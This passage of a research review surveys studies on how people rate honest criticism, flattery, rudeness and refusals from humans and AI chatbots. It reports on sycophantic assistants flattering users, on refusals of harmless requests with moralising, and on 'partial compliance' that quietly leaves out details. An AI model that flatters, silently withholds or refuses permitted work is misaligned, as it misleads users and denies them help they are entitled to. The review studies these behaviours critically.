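None of Amabile's students had written the books, so wounded pride cannot explain why they disliked the harsh reviewer. The books' authors may not have shared the students' respect for the reviewer's intelligence. Paid annotators who compare replies written for other people are in much the same position as the students. They might find a blunt reply more intelligent but less pleasant than a gentle one, and their choice could then depend on whether the instructions stressed expertise or manner.

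### Blaming the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) examined reactions to people who, unlike reviewers, had no influence over the bad news they delivered. In the first of its 11 experiments, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to another, who read it out. Warren (2019), in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*, reports that participants who lost found the person who read out the number less likeable than winners did. This comparison has no neutral group, so it cannot show whether losers blamed the messenger or winners gave the messenger undeserved credit.

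Other experiments showed that the dislike was specific to the messenger. Participants imagined learning from one nurse whether a skin biopsy showed cancer, while a second nurse was there to book a follow-up appointment. Bad news made only the first nurse less likeable. John and colleagues also found that disliking a messenger differs from reacting to information one disagrees with. Their results therefore apply more directly to an assistant that tells users they have miscalculated their savings than to one that disputes their politics.

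John and colleagues attribute the effect to people's desire to make sense of chance events, which leads them to look for someone responsible. Participants reacted more strongly when bad news was unexpected or seemed arbitrary. In one scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay. Participants liked the employee less if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in the planned order.

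Participants also suspected messengers of bad intentions. In one study, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline of the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong liked the researcher who told them the result less than those who guessed right did, and said she had been hoping they would lose. This association does not show that suspicion causes dislike, because people may attribute bad motives to someone they already dislike. John and colleagues therefore varied the messenger's motives separately from the news in two more experiments. Participants who received bad news disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger wished them well.

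Suspicion of actual critics is more reasonable, because people tend to be kind to those they don't dislike. In experiments that the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes, participants had to tell strangers whether a personality or intelligence test the strangers had taken was valid. They tended to call the test valid if the stranger had done well and invalid if the stranger had done badly, even when they knew this was false. They did not show the same kindness to people they disliked. If most people spare others' feelings like this, criticism is some evidence of dislike, and a recipient has some reason to suspect hostility. An assistant has no personal grudge against the user, but the headline experiment suggests that people can see ill will even where it makes no sense.

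Critics also reveal their motives through their phrasing. *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988) reports an experiment in which 83 undergraduates received criticism of their work. Some received specific, considerate criticism that did not blame poor performance on their own failings. Others received vague, inconsiderate criticism that did, and they felt angrier and more tense and expected to be less cooperative in later disagreements with the critic. The experimenters changed several things together, so the students may have resented any of them.

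Unlike Amabile's harsh reviewers, messengers did not gain respect. In one of the studies by John and colleagues, participants thought bearers of bad news were less competent as well. This difference may have arisen because someone who reads out a number has little chance to show intelligence, or because the participants, unlike Amabile's students, had something to lose. If the second explanation is right, users whose plans an assistant criticises may give it less credit for competence than annotators would.

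### Flattery from inside and outside

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined earlier studies of how people try to win favour, for example by paying compliments. Ingratiation slightly improved evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on liking, though the effects varied with the tactic and how obvious it was. Asking users whether an assistant is pleasant might therefore reveal more of a preference for flattery than asking how well it did the job.

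Recipients generally respond better to flattery than onlookers do. Vonk (2002) attributes this largely to vanity, since people want to believe good things about themselves and so have a reason to think the flatterer is sincere. Onlookers don't have that reason and are more likely to wonder what the flatterer wants.

Some onlookers also dislike flattery they have no reason to doubt. An article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016) describes four experiments on how shoppers react when a salesperson compliments another customer's dress sense. The researchers argue that shoppers enviously compare themselves with that customer and immediately dislike the salesperson. Shoppers who then consider whether the salesperson is sincere may form a kinder opinion, but they keep the negative gut feeling.

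Annotators probably have little reason to envy a stranger whose business plan an assistant has praised. Even so, Vonk's explanation predicts that the plan's owner will rate the flattering reply higher than annotators will. A company could test this by having owners and annotators rate the same replies. If owners also penalised criticism more, relying on annotators would lead the company to underestimate how much users dislike honest replies, but training on the owners' ratings instead would discourage honest criticism even more.

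### Expecting honesty to go badly

People avoid honest conversations partly because they expect the other person to react badly, and this expectation is often too pessimistic. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned participants to be honest, be kind or simply pay attention to how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Other participants imagined doing the same and predicted the results. Honesty was more enjoyable, created more connection and did less harm to relationships than they predicted. In an earlier version of the paper, Levine and Cohen reported that honest participants felt at least as connected to others as the other two groups did.

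Those measures came from the speakers, who might not have noticed that they had offended someone. Levine and Cohen therefore also brought pairs of people into the laboratory and asked both about their conversations. In one experiment, participants gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them and overestimated how negatively that person would react.

Honesty can make a speaker less liked even when listeners react better than the speaker expected, as when a friend's liking falls by one point instead of the predicted two. The participants were also talking to people who knew them and had reasons to forgive them. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* reports that Levine and Cohen defined honesty as "speaking in accordance with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings". Participants could therefore put things gently, and probably few of them sounded like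 Amabile's reviewer.

People make a similar mistake in arguments. In four studies with 1,707 people, Dorison and Minson's *You can't handle the truth!* found that participants consistently overestimated how threatened their opponents felt by the disagreement. Dorison and Minson attribute this to people's excessive faith in the objectivity of their own views. Someone who thinks the facts are plainly on their side may assume that an opponent who resists them must be feeling defensive.

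These findings are a reason to be cautious about the claim that users punish disagreement. The experts in Ye and colleagues' survey who think users prefer sycophancy may be right, but people often overestimate how badly others will take honesty, and researchers predicting how users will react to an assistant may well do the same.

### People who ask for criticism

People sometimes prefer criticism to praise. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, asked 87 students of French to rate their interest in two kinds of instructor from 1 to 7. Advanced students gave an average of 5.45 to an instructor who focused on their mistakes and how to fix them, and 4.25 to one who focused on what they did well. Beginners rated the two almost equally, at 4.92 and 4.96.

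In a second study, 81 students listed things they did to help the environment, then chose whether a consultant should tell them which of these were effective or which were ineffective. Among regular members of environmental groups, 92% chose to hear about the ineffective ones, but so did 74% of the others. Feeling like an expert can be enough to make people more likely to seek criticism. In a third study, Finkelstein and Fishbach asked women how often they had manicures, giving some a set of answers that made their habits look frequent and others a set that made them look rare. The two groups had manicures about equally often, but all of the women in the first group asked what they could improve about their nail care, compared with 74% in the second.

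Finkelstein and Fishbach think novices and experts use feedback for different purposes. Novices are still deciding whether a goal is worth pursuing, and praise encourages them. Experts are already committed and want to know where they need to put in more effort. In a later part of the environmental study, the researchers randomly gave students praise or criticism, regardless of which they had asked for, and invited them to promise part of a possible $25 prize to Greenpeace. After praise, novices promised an average of $8.31 and experts $2.92. After criticism, novices promised $1.24 and experts $8.53.

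An assistant that challenged experienced programmers and encouraged beginners might therefore help both groups persevere. Its ratings are harder to predict, because Finkelstein and Fishbach measured which feedback people chose and what they did afterwards, not whether they liked the person who gave it. A student can ask an instructor to point out every mistake, learn a lot from the answers and still give the instructor a poor evaluation. The criticism in these studies was also mild and came with ways to improve, so the results are better evidence that people want useful correction than that they tolerate harshness.

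In a series of experiments, Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues found that people often underestimate how much others want such feedback. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists conducted several experiments on giving and receiving feedback*, speakers who got more feedback from their partners on a practice speech tended to improve more in the final one.

### Usefulness and time

People welcome the truth less when nobody can act on it. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, conclude that honest feedback can strengthen relationships and help people grow, especially when the speaker makes it easy to accept. But they think honesty can damage relationships when it causes unnecessary harm, as when someone tells a friend that they dislike a present. Levine similarly argues that after a bad presentation, most people would say a kind lie is better for the presenter if they can no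 longer improve the presentation or learn anything from the criticism.

She adds that a lie of this sort can increase trust in the liar's kindness, even if the recipient knows it was a lie, while reducing trust in what the liar says. A general survey question about whether users trust an assistant may combine these two kinds of trust, so a flattering assistant could score well with people who would not rely on its facts.

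It may become clear only later whether a truth is useful, but honesty can also have immediate benefits. *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate* (Le, Chee and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 214 couples who each discussed a change they wanted in their partner, on topics chosen because participants were willing to raise them but found them most uncomfortable. When people were more honest, or seemed so to their partners, couples tended to report greater well-being and satisfaction straight after the conversation, and the partners were more motivated to change. Some benefits also emerged over the following three months. The researchers had expected the initial sting to cancel out any immediate gain in well-being and the benefits to appear mainly later.

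This is encouraging evidence about honesty within couples, but it reveals little about harsh honesty. Participants rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7 on average, while observers rated their bluntness at only 1.74 out of 5. The researchers also did not assign anyone to be honest or dishonest, so happier couples may have found it easier to speak openly.

Levine and Cohen also found a delayed benefit in the earlier version of their paper, where participants reported more meaning in their lives a week after a short but intense honest conversation. Resentment of a critic may also fade, as bad feelings tend to, while the advice remains useful. Users usually rate an assistant's reply within minutes, before they have time to benefit from it. The bread seller from the earlier example might need a month of sales at $16 to learn that the assistant was right about the price.

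## How people react to rude, cold and refusing machines

Nearly all the research described so far had people judging other people, but people also apply many of their social rules to computers, as Clifford Nass and other researchers found from the 1990s onwards. For instance, people give more help to a computer that has helped them. According to *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), compliments from a computer can also please people about as much as compliments from a person. Rudeness from a machine might therefore hurt too, though users might forgive more from an assistant because it can't hold a grudge against them.

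### A rude waiter

Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to a polite or rude robot waiter in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*. Each of 24 students sat at a table in a robotics lab next to an experimenter playing another customer. A hidden operator controlled a humanoid robot that offered refreshments and brought the order. Every student saw four scenes, one for each combination of a polite or rude robot and a polite or rude customer. The rude robot asked one complaining customer "are you blind?" and told a courteous one that messy customers were not welcome.

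The robot brought the order in every scene, but the students thought the rude robot was worse at its job. On a five-point scale, the polite robot averaged 4.27 for competence and 4.23 for fairness, while the rude one averaged 2.57 and 2.48. In Amabile's study, by contrast, harsh book reviewers seemed more intelligent than kind ones. Both results can be right, because reviewers are expected to find fault and waiters are expected to be courteous. The rude robot also gave slightly worse service. When a customer asked how long the cheesecake would take, it replied "It takes as long as it takes", whereas the polite robot promised a polite customer tea "in a second".

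The students rated the rude robot as fairer when the customer had been rude first (3.12) than when the customer had been polite (1.83). Some also found it odd when the robot stayed friendly to a rude customer. Yet when the researchers asked them in general about robots being rude to rude people, 17 of the 24 disapproved at least partly, mainly because they thought robots have no feelings and so no right to act offended. People may therefore excuse a particular machine's rudeness in the moment for reasons they would reject on reflection. But few users insult an assistant before it is curt with them, so provocation could rarely excuse its curtness.

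The experiment had no neutral robot, and Kaptelinin and colleagues suggest adding one. The middle of the scale is a poor substitute here too, because people expect a waiter to be polite. One student called the robot that was polite to a polite customer "perfectly adequate". Measured from the middle of the scale, the students would seem to have mainly rewarded politeness, since the polite robot's competence rating was 1.27 points above it and the rude robot's was 0.43 below. If ordinary politeness is the neutral point, most of the 1.70-point gap is a penalty for rudeness.

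The students were also bystanders, partly because the researchers wanted to avoid having a robot insult them directly. The study therefore can't show how harshly the target of an insult would judge the robot.

### Coldness and incompetence in three steps

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. In this part of the study, 58 people talked to all nine versions about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales. If users penalize coldness more than they reward extra warmth, the step from minimal to medium warmth should affect ratings more than the step from medium to maximal.

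That comparison is fair only if the steps were about the same size, and participants' ratings of the chatbot show they were not. Perceived warmth rose by 1.75 points from minimal to medium and by 1.08 from medium to maximal. Perceived competence rose by 2.47 and then by only 0.50 over the same two steps.

These ratings are a check on the instructions. The outcomes are participants' resulting opinions of the chatbot. The table gives the improvement at each step, averaged over the levels of the other quality. Where the paper omits the upper step, the figure is the difference between the two steps it does give.

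| Improvement in | Warmth: minimal to medium | Warmth: medium to maximal | Competence: minimal to medium | Competence: medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.54 | 0.06 | 1.97 | 0.34 |
| Usefulness | 0.67 | −0.14 | 2.56 | 0.45 |
| Frustration (reduction) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.95 | 0.21 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| Similarity to the user | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.06 |

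The lower step is larger in every row. For competence, much of this is because perceived competence changed about five times as much in the lower step as in the upper one. Each additional point of perceived competence went with 0.80 points of trust in the lower step and 0.68 in the upper. For usefulness, the figures were 1.04 and 0.91. These relationships are close to linear, so losing a point of perceived competence did not lower trust much more than gaining one raised it. Closeness and similarity rose more slowly in the upper step, and frustration fell about half as fast, but that step covered only half a point of perceived competence, which is a small base for calculating these rates.

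The result for warmth is harder to explain by the size of the steps, because a cold chatbot lost more than an especially warm one gained even after allowing for the steps being unequal. Each additional point of perceived warmth went with 0.31 more points of trust in the lower step and 0.05 in the upper one. The gain in closeness per point fell less, from 0.34 to 0.15, while usefulness did not improve at all in the upper step.

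This is fairly good evidence for the neutral-point claim as it applies to coldness, but the estimates are rough. Each step in trust has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true steps could be much closer together than 0.54 and 0.06, and the paper does not test the difference between them. Medium warmth may also have been friendly rather than neutral, in which case the lower step includes some reward for friendliness. Kadambi and colleagues did not ask participants how much they liked the chatbot, so the nearest substitutes are closeness and frustration.

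The same data suggest that ability matters more than manner for trust and usefulness. From the minimal to the maximal level, perceived warmth rose by 2.83 points and perceived competence by 2.97, so the two ranges were about equally wide. Trust rose by 0.60 with warmth and 2.31 with competence, and usefulness rose by 0.53 with warmth and 3.02 with competence. Warmth had the larger effect on closeness, similarity and how human the chatbot seemed. However, the chatbot's instructions defined competence in terms of intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence, not accuracy, so a confident mistake that nobody noticed could have counted as competent.

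Coldness also lowered perceived competence less than the waiter's rudeness did. Going from medium to minimal warmth lowered it by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, whereas rudeness lowered it by 1.70 points on a five-point scale. The settings are too different for a precise comparison, but users may not treat an unfriendly assistant and an insulting one alike.

### When friendliness backfires

Warmth stops helping at some point, and may even become a drawback. In an experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a plan for flood barriers in an invented city, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' advice on the plan's budget. Making the assistant warmer, by having it praise their questions and use emojis, did not raise trust, perhaps because participants already rated the neutral version 4.49 out of 7 for warmth.

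Among participants whose assistant did not tailor its explanations to their background, the warm version was less persuasive than the neutral one, lowering their confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale. The praise may have looked like salesmanship, or the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but Yazan and colleagues tested neither explanation. The effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once they controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

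Sun and Wang studied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. After the user gave an opinion, half of the chatbots adopted it and half kept presenting both sides. Within each group, half praised the user and half stayed neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot was, including whether it was pretending just to please its users.

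The neutral chatbot that presented both sides scored 3.71 out of 7 for authenticity. Praise alone raised this to 4.03, and agreement alone to 4.09. A chatbot that both praised and agreed scored 3.55, the lowest of the four, although it would have scored 4.41 if the two effects had added up. Participants seem to have accepted either praise or agreement as sincere but grown suspicious of the two together. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had adopted his view, thought it agreed because "I was making good points".

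Users who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Sun and Wang estimate that, by changing how authentic the chatbot seemed, switching to the user's view lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. Praise also increased trust by making the chatbot seem more like a person, and agreement increased some kinds of trust by irritating users less. Users therefore did not necessarily trust the flattering chatbot less overall, even though it seemed fake.

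The participants also barely noticed the praise. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as encouragement and warmth, and the neutral ones 4.81. It is odd that so small a difference reversed the effect of agreement, and the evidence for the reversal is not strong (p = 0.033), so the experiment needs repeating. Sun and Wang left out a hostile chatbot on purpose, because they were studying flattery and companies train their assistants to avoid hostility. Their experiment therefore can't show whether users punish flattery as much as rudeness. It does suggest that flattery can make users think less of an assistant, as do the unfavourable views of obsequious chatbots in Rehani and colleagues' samples.

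### Refusals: the wording and the missing answer

A refusal leaves the user without what they asked for, however kind the wording. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the wording matters. The 480 participants were given requests to put to a chatbot and a harmless or malicious motive to imagine, such as wanting classic jokes to fill a coffee-table book or to offend a particular group. Each participant rated eight prepared replies.

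Some replies gave a full answer. Direct refusals only declined, while other refusals also gave a reason or offered something related. In partial compliance, the chatbot gave general information about the topic but left out the useful details without saying so. The table shows how far each kind of refusal was from a full answer on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
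|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.45 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.62 |

The 3.45 points of satisfaction lost to a direct refusal can be roughly divided between manner and missing content. Giving a reason recovered 0.77 points, or 22%. Both replies withheld everything the user had asked for, so this is the closest estimate of the effect of manner, although a reason is also information. Partial compliance still lost 1.41 points, or 41% of the loss from a direct refusal. Its tone was cooperative, so most of that loss probably came from the missing details.

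The remaining 1.27 points, or 37%, could be due to manner or to the unmet request, because partial compliance differs from a refusal with a reason in both respects. It leaves out the explicit "no" and adds general information that meets part of the request. On these assumptions, manner accounts for between a fifth and three fifths of the penalty for a direct refusal, and the unmet request accounts for the rest.

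Users may also have penalized the refusals partly because the requests were ordinary and seemed harmless. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and a user who gets "I can't answer that" to such a question has good reason to be annoyed. Users might mind much less when they can see why an assistant would refuse.

Partial compliance was the best-liked refusal but also the least candid, much like the vague reply to the bread seller. Participants thought it had mostly done what they asked, rating its compliance only 1.34 points below that of a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep users engaged without giving out harmful details, but a user who doesn't know that something is missing won't look for it elsewhere.

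Users can be just as hard on an assistant that admits it doesn't know. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up answers (hallucinations), and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation again helped, raising average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals did not significantly change how participants rated the other answers.

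Real refusals are often less neutral than the ones in these experiments. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 replies and found that most models justified refusals on ethical grounds in ways that shifted the blame onto the user. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) found that chatbots tend to apologise and then moralise when they refuse. Users may object to the criticism in such replies or to the refusal itself.

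Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. He separated ethical refusals, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", from technical ones, such as an admission that the model has no real-time data. Ethical refusals won less often than technical ones. They won only 8% of the time, against 36% for ordinary replies, according to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. (Visitors can also declare a tie, so an ordinary reply wins less than half the time.)

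Moralising alone may not explain why users judge ethical and technical refusals differently, because the competing reply also matters. If one model lacks real-time data, the other probably does too, so a technical refusal may be compared with another disappointing reply, whereas an ethical refusal may be compared with an actual answer. To isolate the effect of moralising, researchers would need to show people ethical and technical refusals of the same request, next to the same competing reply.

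*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), also by Pasch, found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any type of refusal, although their participants liked it best. A developer who relies on such models to judge responses may therefore end up with an assistant that refuses in a way users particularly dislike.

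Refusals can also drive users away. To isolate the effect of a refusal, Kireyev compared almost identical requests in public chat logs that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, partly by chance. Of 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, seven showed a clear effect, with a refusal lowering the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one the estimate pointed towards more messages after a refusal. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users trying the same request again, in which case the extra messages may reflect annoyance rather than engagement.

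## What happens to ratings when an assistant challenges its user

Unlike a refusal, a challenge gives the user an answer, though it may be one they don't want. Several research teams have measured how challenges affect ratings by instructing assistants to affirm users, question them or do neither. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the teams compared different assistants.

### Affirming replies against disapproving ones

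In March 2026, *Science* published a fuller version of Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts. It added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum users. In the remaining experiment, participants talked through a conflict of their own over eight turns.

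Affirming replies scored higher on every measure of approval. On seven-point scales, participants rated the quality of these replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher, depending on the experiment, and their own likelihood of returning 0.61 to 0.96 points higher. Trust in the affirming assistant was also higher, by 0.43 to 0.68 points for its ability and 0.45 to 0.68 for its integrity. A check using models that treat ratings as ordered categories instead of equal steps led to the same conclusions.

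Participants still mostly thought the disapproving assistant's replies were fairly good, even though it had criticised their conduct. In the live conversations, the gain of 0.46 points was a rise of about 9%, so the disapproving assistant must have averaged about 5 out of 7.

The advantage of affirmation was also no larger when the conflict was the participant's own. It should have been larger if vanity makes people receptive to flattery, as Vonk argues. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The imagined dilemmas had a clear culprit, while in the live conversations Cheng and colleagues steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes to avoid distressing them. People might rate an assistant less generously if it told them they had wrecked their marriage.

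The researchers also varied style in the experiment with 804 people. Half of the replies were warm, informal and human-like, and the other half were neutral and machine-like. Style did not significantly affect quality ratings, willingness to return or trust in the assistant's ability, and a warm style did not significantly reduce the effect of disapproval on any of the three.

The result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that extra friendliness doesn't make up for disapproval, which may discourage anyone who hopes that tact will make criticism acceptable. But the machine-like replies were not rude, and the study seems not to have tested coldness. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, coldness harmed trust more than extra warmth helped it. The result from Cheng and colleagues therefore leaves open how much worse a cold or insulting critic would have done.

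The exception was trust in the assistant's integrity, which warmth and affirmation together raised by 0.57 points less than the sum of their separate effects. If the 0.61-point gain from affirmation in this experiment refers to the machine-like replies, as is usual in such an analysis, then affirmation added almost nothing to trust in a warm assistant's integrity. Sun and Wang's participants were similarly suspicious of a chatbot that both praised them and agreed with them. However, the evidence for the interaction between warmth and affirmation is weak, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

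In a third experiment, 801 people rated replies that an AI had written. Some were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Believing that a person wrote it raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 for affirmation. It raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points, compared with 0.68 for affirmation.

Participants often described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. They gave it some of the credit for honesty that an honest critic may not get, as the research on human critics showed.

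The same thing happens in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. People preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to disagreeable ones that challenged them, and chose the validating ones when they could. They also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

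The third of these experiments separated facts from validation. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how some of the affirming and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but validation was what made the conversations enjoyable. A chatbot might therefore be able to present unwelcome facts without spoiling the conversation if it also found something to validate.

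Neither team's main comparison had a neutral arm, so the gap in ratings could reflect a reward for agreement, a penalty for disagreement, or both. Rathje and colleagues had a control group that chatted about owning cats and dogs. This gives a baseline for political attitudes but perhaps not for enjoyment, since a chat about pets may be more enjoyable than any argument about abortion. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing arm and explain that neutral replies were hard to write because people often took them as implicit approval. For example, someone who confesses to leaving a friend stranded and gets only practical suggestions may well conclude that the assistant sees nothing wrong.

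The affirming assistant in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do. The 9% gap is therefore roughly how much an ordinary assistant's quality ratings would fall if a company made it disapprove of what users had done. The gap isn't evidence that users want more affirmation than they already get.

### More and less agreeable than the default

Naveed and Fain tested changes in both directions from a default assistant. In their policy discussions, roughly 50 people talked to each of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After adjustment for other differences, participants rated the objective version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

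Ratings for respect fell furthest, although the objective version was instructed to remain respectful and avoid needless harshness. It was also instructed to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change it. Users may have felt disrespected by a chatbot that would not give way, however politely it spoke.

The paper compares the objective version with each of the others, so subtracting one difference from another shows how the sycophantic versions compared with the default.

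| Difference from the default | Objective | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | −0.78 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Satisfaction | −0.64 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

The sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default, and most of the differences were slightly negative. With such small groups, the experiment could have missed a real gain of 0.2 points, but it would probably have detected a gain as large as the losses.

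By the agreement benchmark described earlier, the objective version was no further from the default than the strongly sycophantic one, so distance from the default does not explain the imbalance. The objective version agreed 16.9 percentage points less often than the default and scored 0.78 lower for respect. The strongly sycophantic version agreed 17.8 points more often and scored only 0.03 higher. The default had already scored about 4.4 for respect, which left room for a gain of only about 0.6, but the actual gain was much smaller than that.

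The comparison is less clear on other benchmarks. In replies to personal questions and statements, the objective version validated the user 50% of the time, the default 78% and both sycophantic versions 94%, so the drop from default to objective was nearly twice the rise from default to sycophantic. When users said they liked an argument, poem or piece of mathematics, the default gave more favourable feedback in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a clear result, which left little room for an increase. The sycophantic versions did so slightly less often, in 90% to 92%. They also agreed with users least on political statements, which are the closest match to what participants discussed. The instructions may therefore have changed the conversations less than the average benchmark suggests.

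Participants' behaviour showed less displeasure than their ratings did. They exchanged about as many messages per discussion with the objective version (3.57) as with the default (3.38), although the study required a minimum. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote complaint emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added 14.65 words on average, compared with 6.69 for the mildly sycophantic version, which suggests they took its criticism seriously. The final emails were of similar quality in all four groups.

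People's confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of discussions with the default, although the evidence for a difference among the four versions is borderline after correction for multiple tests. People may have rated the objective version lower because it made them less sure of themselves, even though a good adviser should sometimes do that.

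After a simulated user repeatedly disputed each version's answers to factual questions, the objective version had 81.9% right, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain call the contrast between these scores and the participants' ratings an "accuracy-approval gap". But participants never saw those questions, so they did not knowingly reject a more accurate assistant. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

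*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) looked only at sycophancy above the default level, but with far more data. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest some money or how much tax an imaginary person owed. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then spent a few minutes talking to a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and for others to a version with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

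The instruction raised the share of considerations that supported the participant's leaning from 62% with the baseline chatbot to 77% with the more sycophantic version. But users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. That last choice had small stakes, because the researchers carried it out for a random 1% of participants.

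These effects are tiny, and the one on demand is only marginally significant (p < 0.10). But the study included about 10,000 conversations, enough to detect even a modest preference for extra flattery, so the results matter mainly because they rule one out.

In the same experiment, flattery failed to raise ratings but a newer model did, so a ceiling on ratings cannot explain the failure. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2. Participants rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation beyond which more stops being welcome.

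The researchers also note that their results don't mean people dislike sycophancy as such. No version in the experiment was less agreeable than the baseline, so it can't show what users would have thought of a challenge. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the baseline, though every one gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. Users of a typical model might therefore have welcomed a little more support than it gave.

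Usefulness ratings may also have dropped because a chatbot that spent its time arguing for what people already thought gave them less information. Talking to the baseline chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and the researchers think this was because it gave them information. Usefulness ratings fell more than enjoyment ratings, which fits a lack of information slightly better than irritation at the flattery.

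The decisions were also impersonal. Few people feel hurt when a chatbot doubts their estimate of someone else's tax bill, or proud when it agrees. Validation could matter much more to someone deciding whether to leave a partner.

### A neutral assistant in between

Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal decisions of that kind using three assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, which all had the same instructions on tone. In one experiment, 500 people each described a situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with all three assistants, which they knew only as Models A, B and C. They then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

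A majority, 54.6%, chose the affirming assistant. The paper's test statistic (χ² = 103.35) fits only one split of the other 227 people between the remaining two assistants: 125 and 102, or 25.0% and 20.4% of all choices. The statistic doesn't show which of the two came second.

Even without knowing the order, these results fit poorly with the neutral-point claim. If people mainly punish challenges, the neutral assistant should have been close to the affirming one, with the challenging one far behind. Instead, the affirming assistant was about 30 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and only 4.6 points separated the other two. Depending on the order, people slightly preferred either the neutral assistant or the challenging one, but a gap of 23 people out of 227 could easily be due to chance.

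However, the format of the experiment may have hidden a penalty, because a first choice doesn't show how much someone disliked the alternatives. All 273 people who chose the affirming assistant could have found the neutral one acceptable and the challenging one insufferable, and still made the same choice. Complete rankings would help detect such a penalty, and separate ratings of each assistant would help more.

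People who chose the affirming assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. So people who prefer affirmation don't necessarily think it is better advice. The remaining 45.4% of participants preferred something else, and a company that reported only the most popular assistant would miss this large minority, who might be happier with a more sceptical one.

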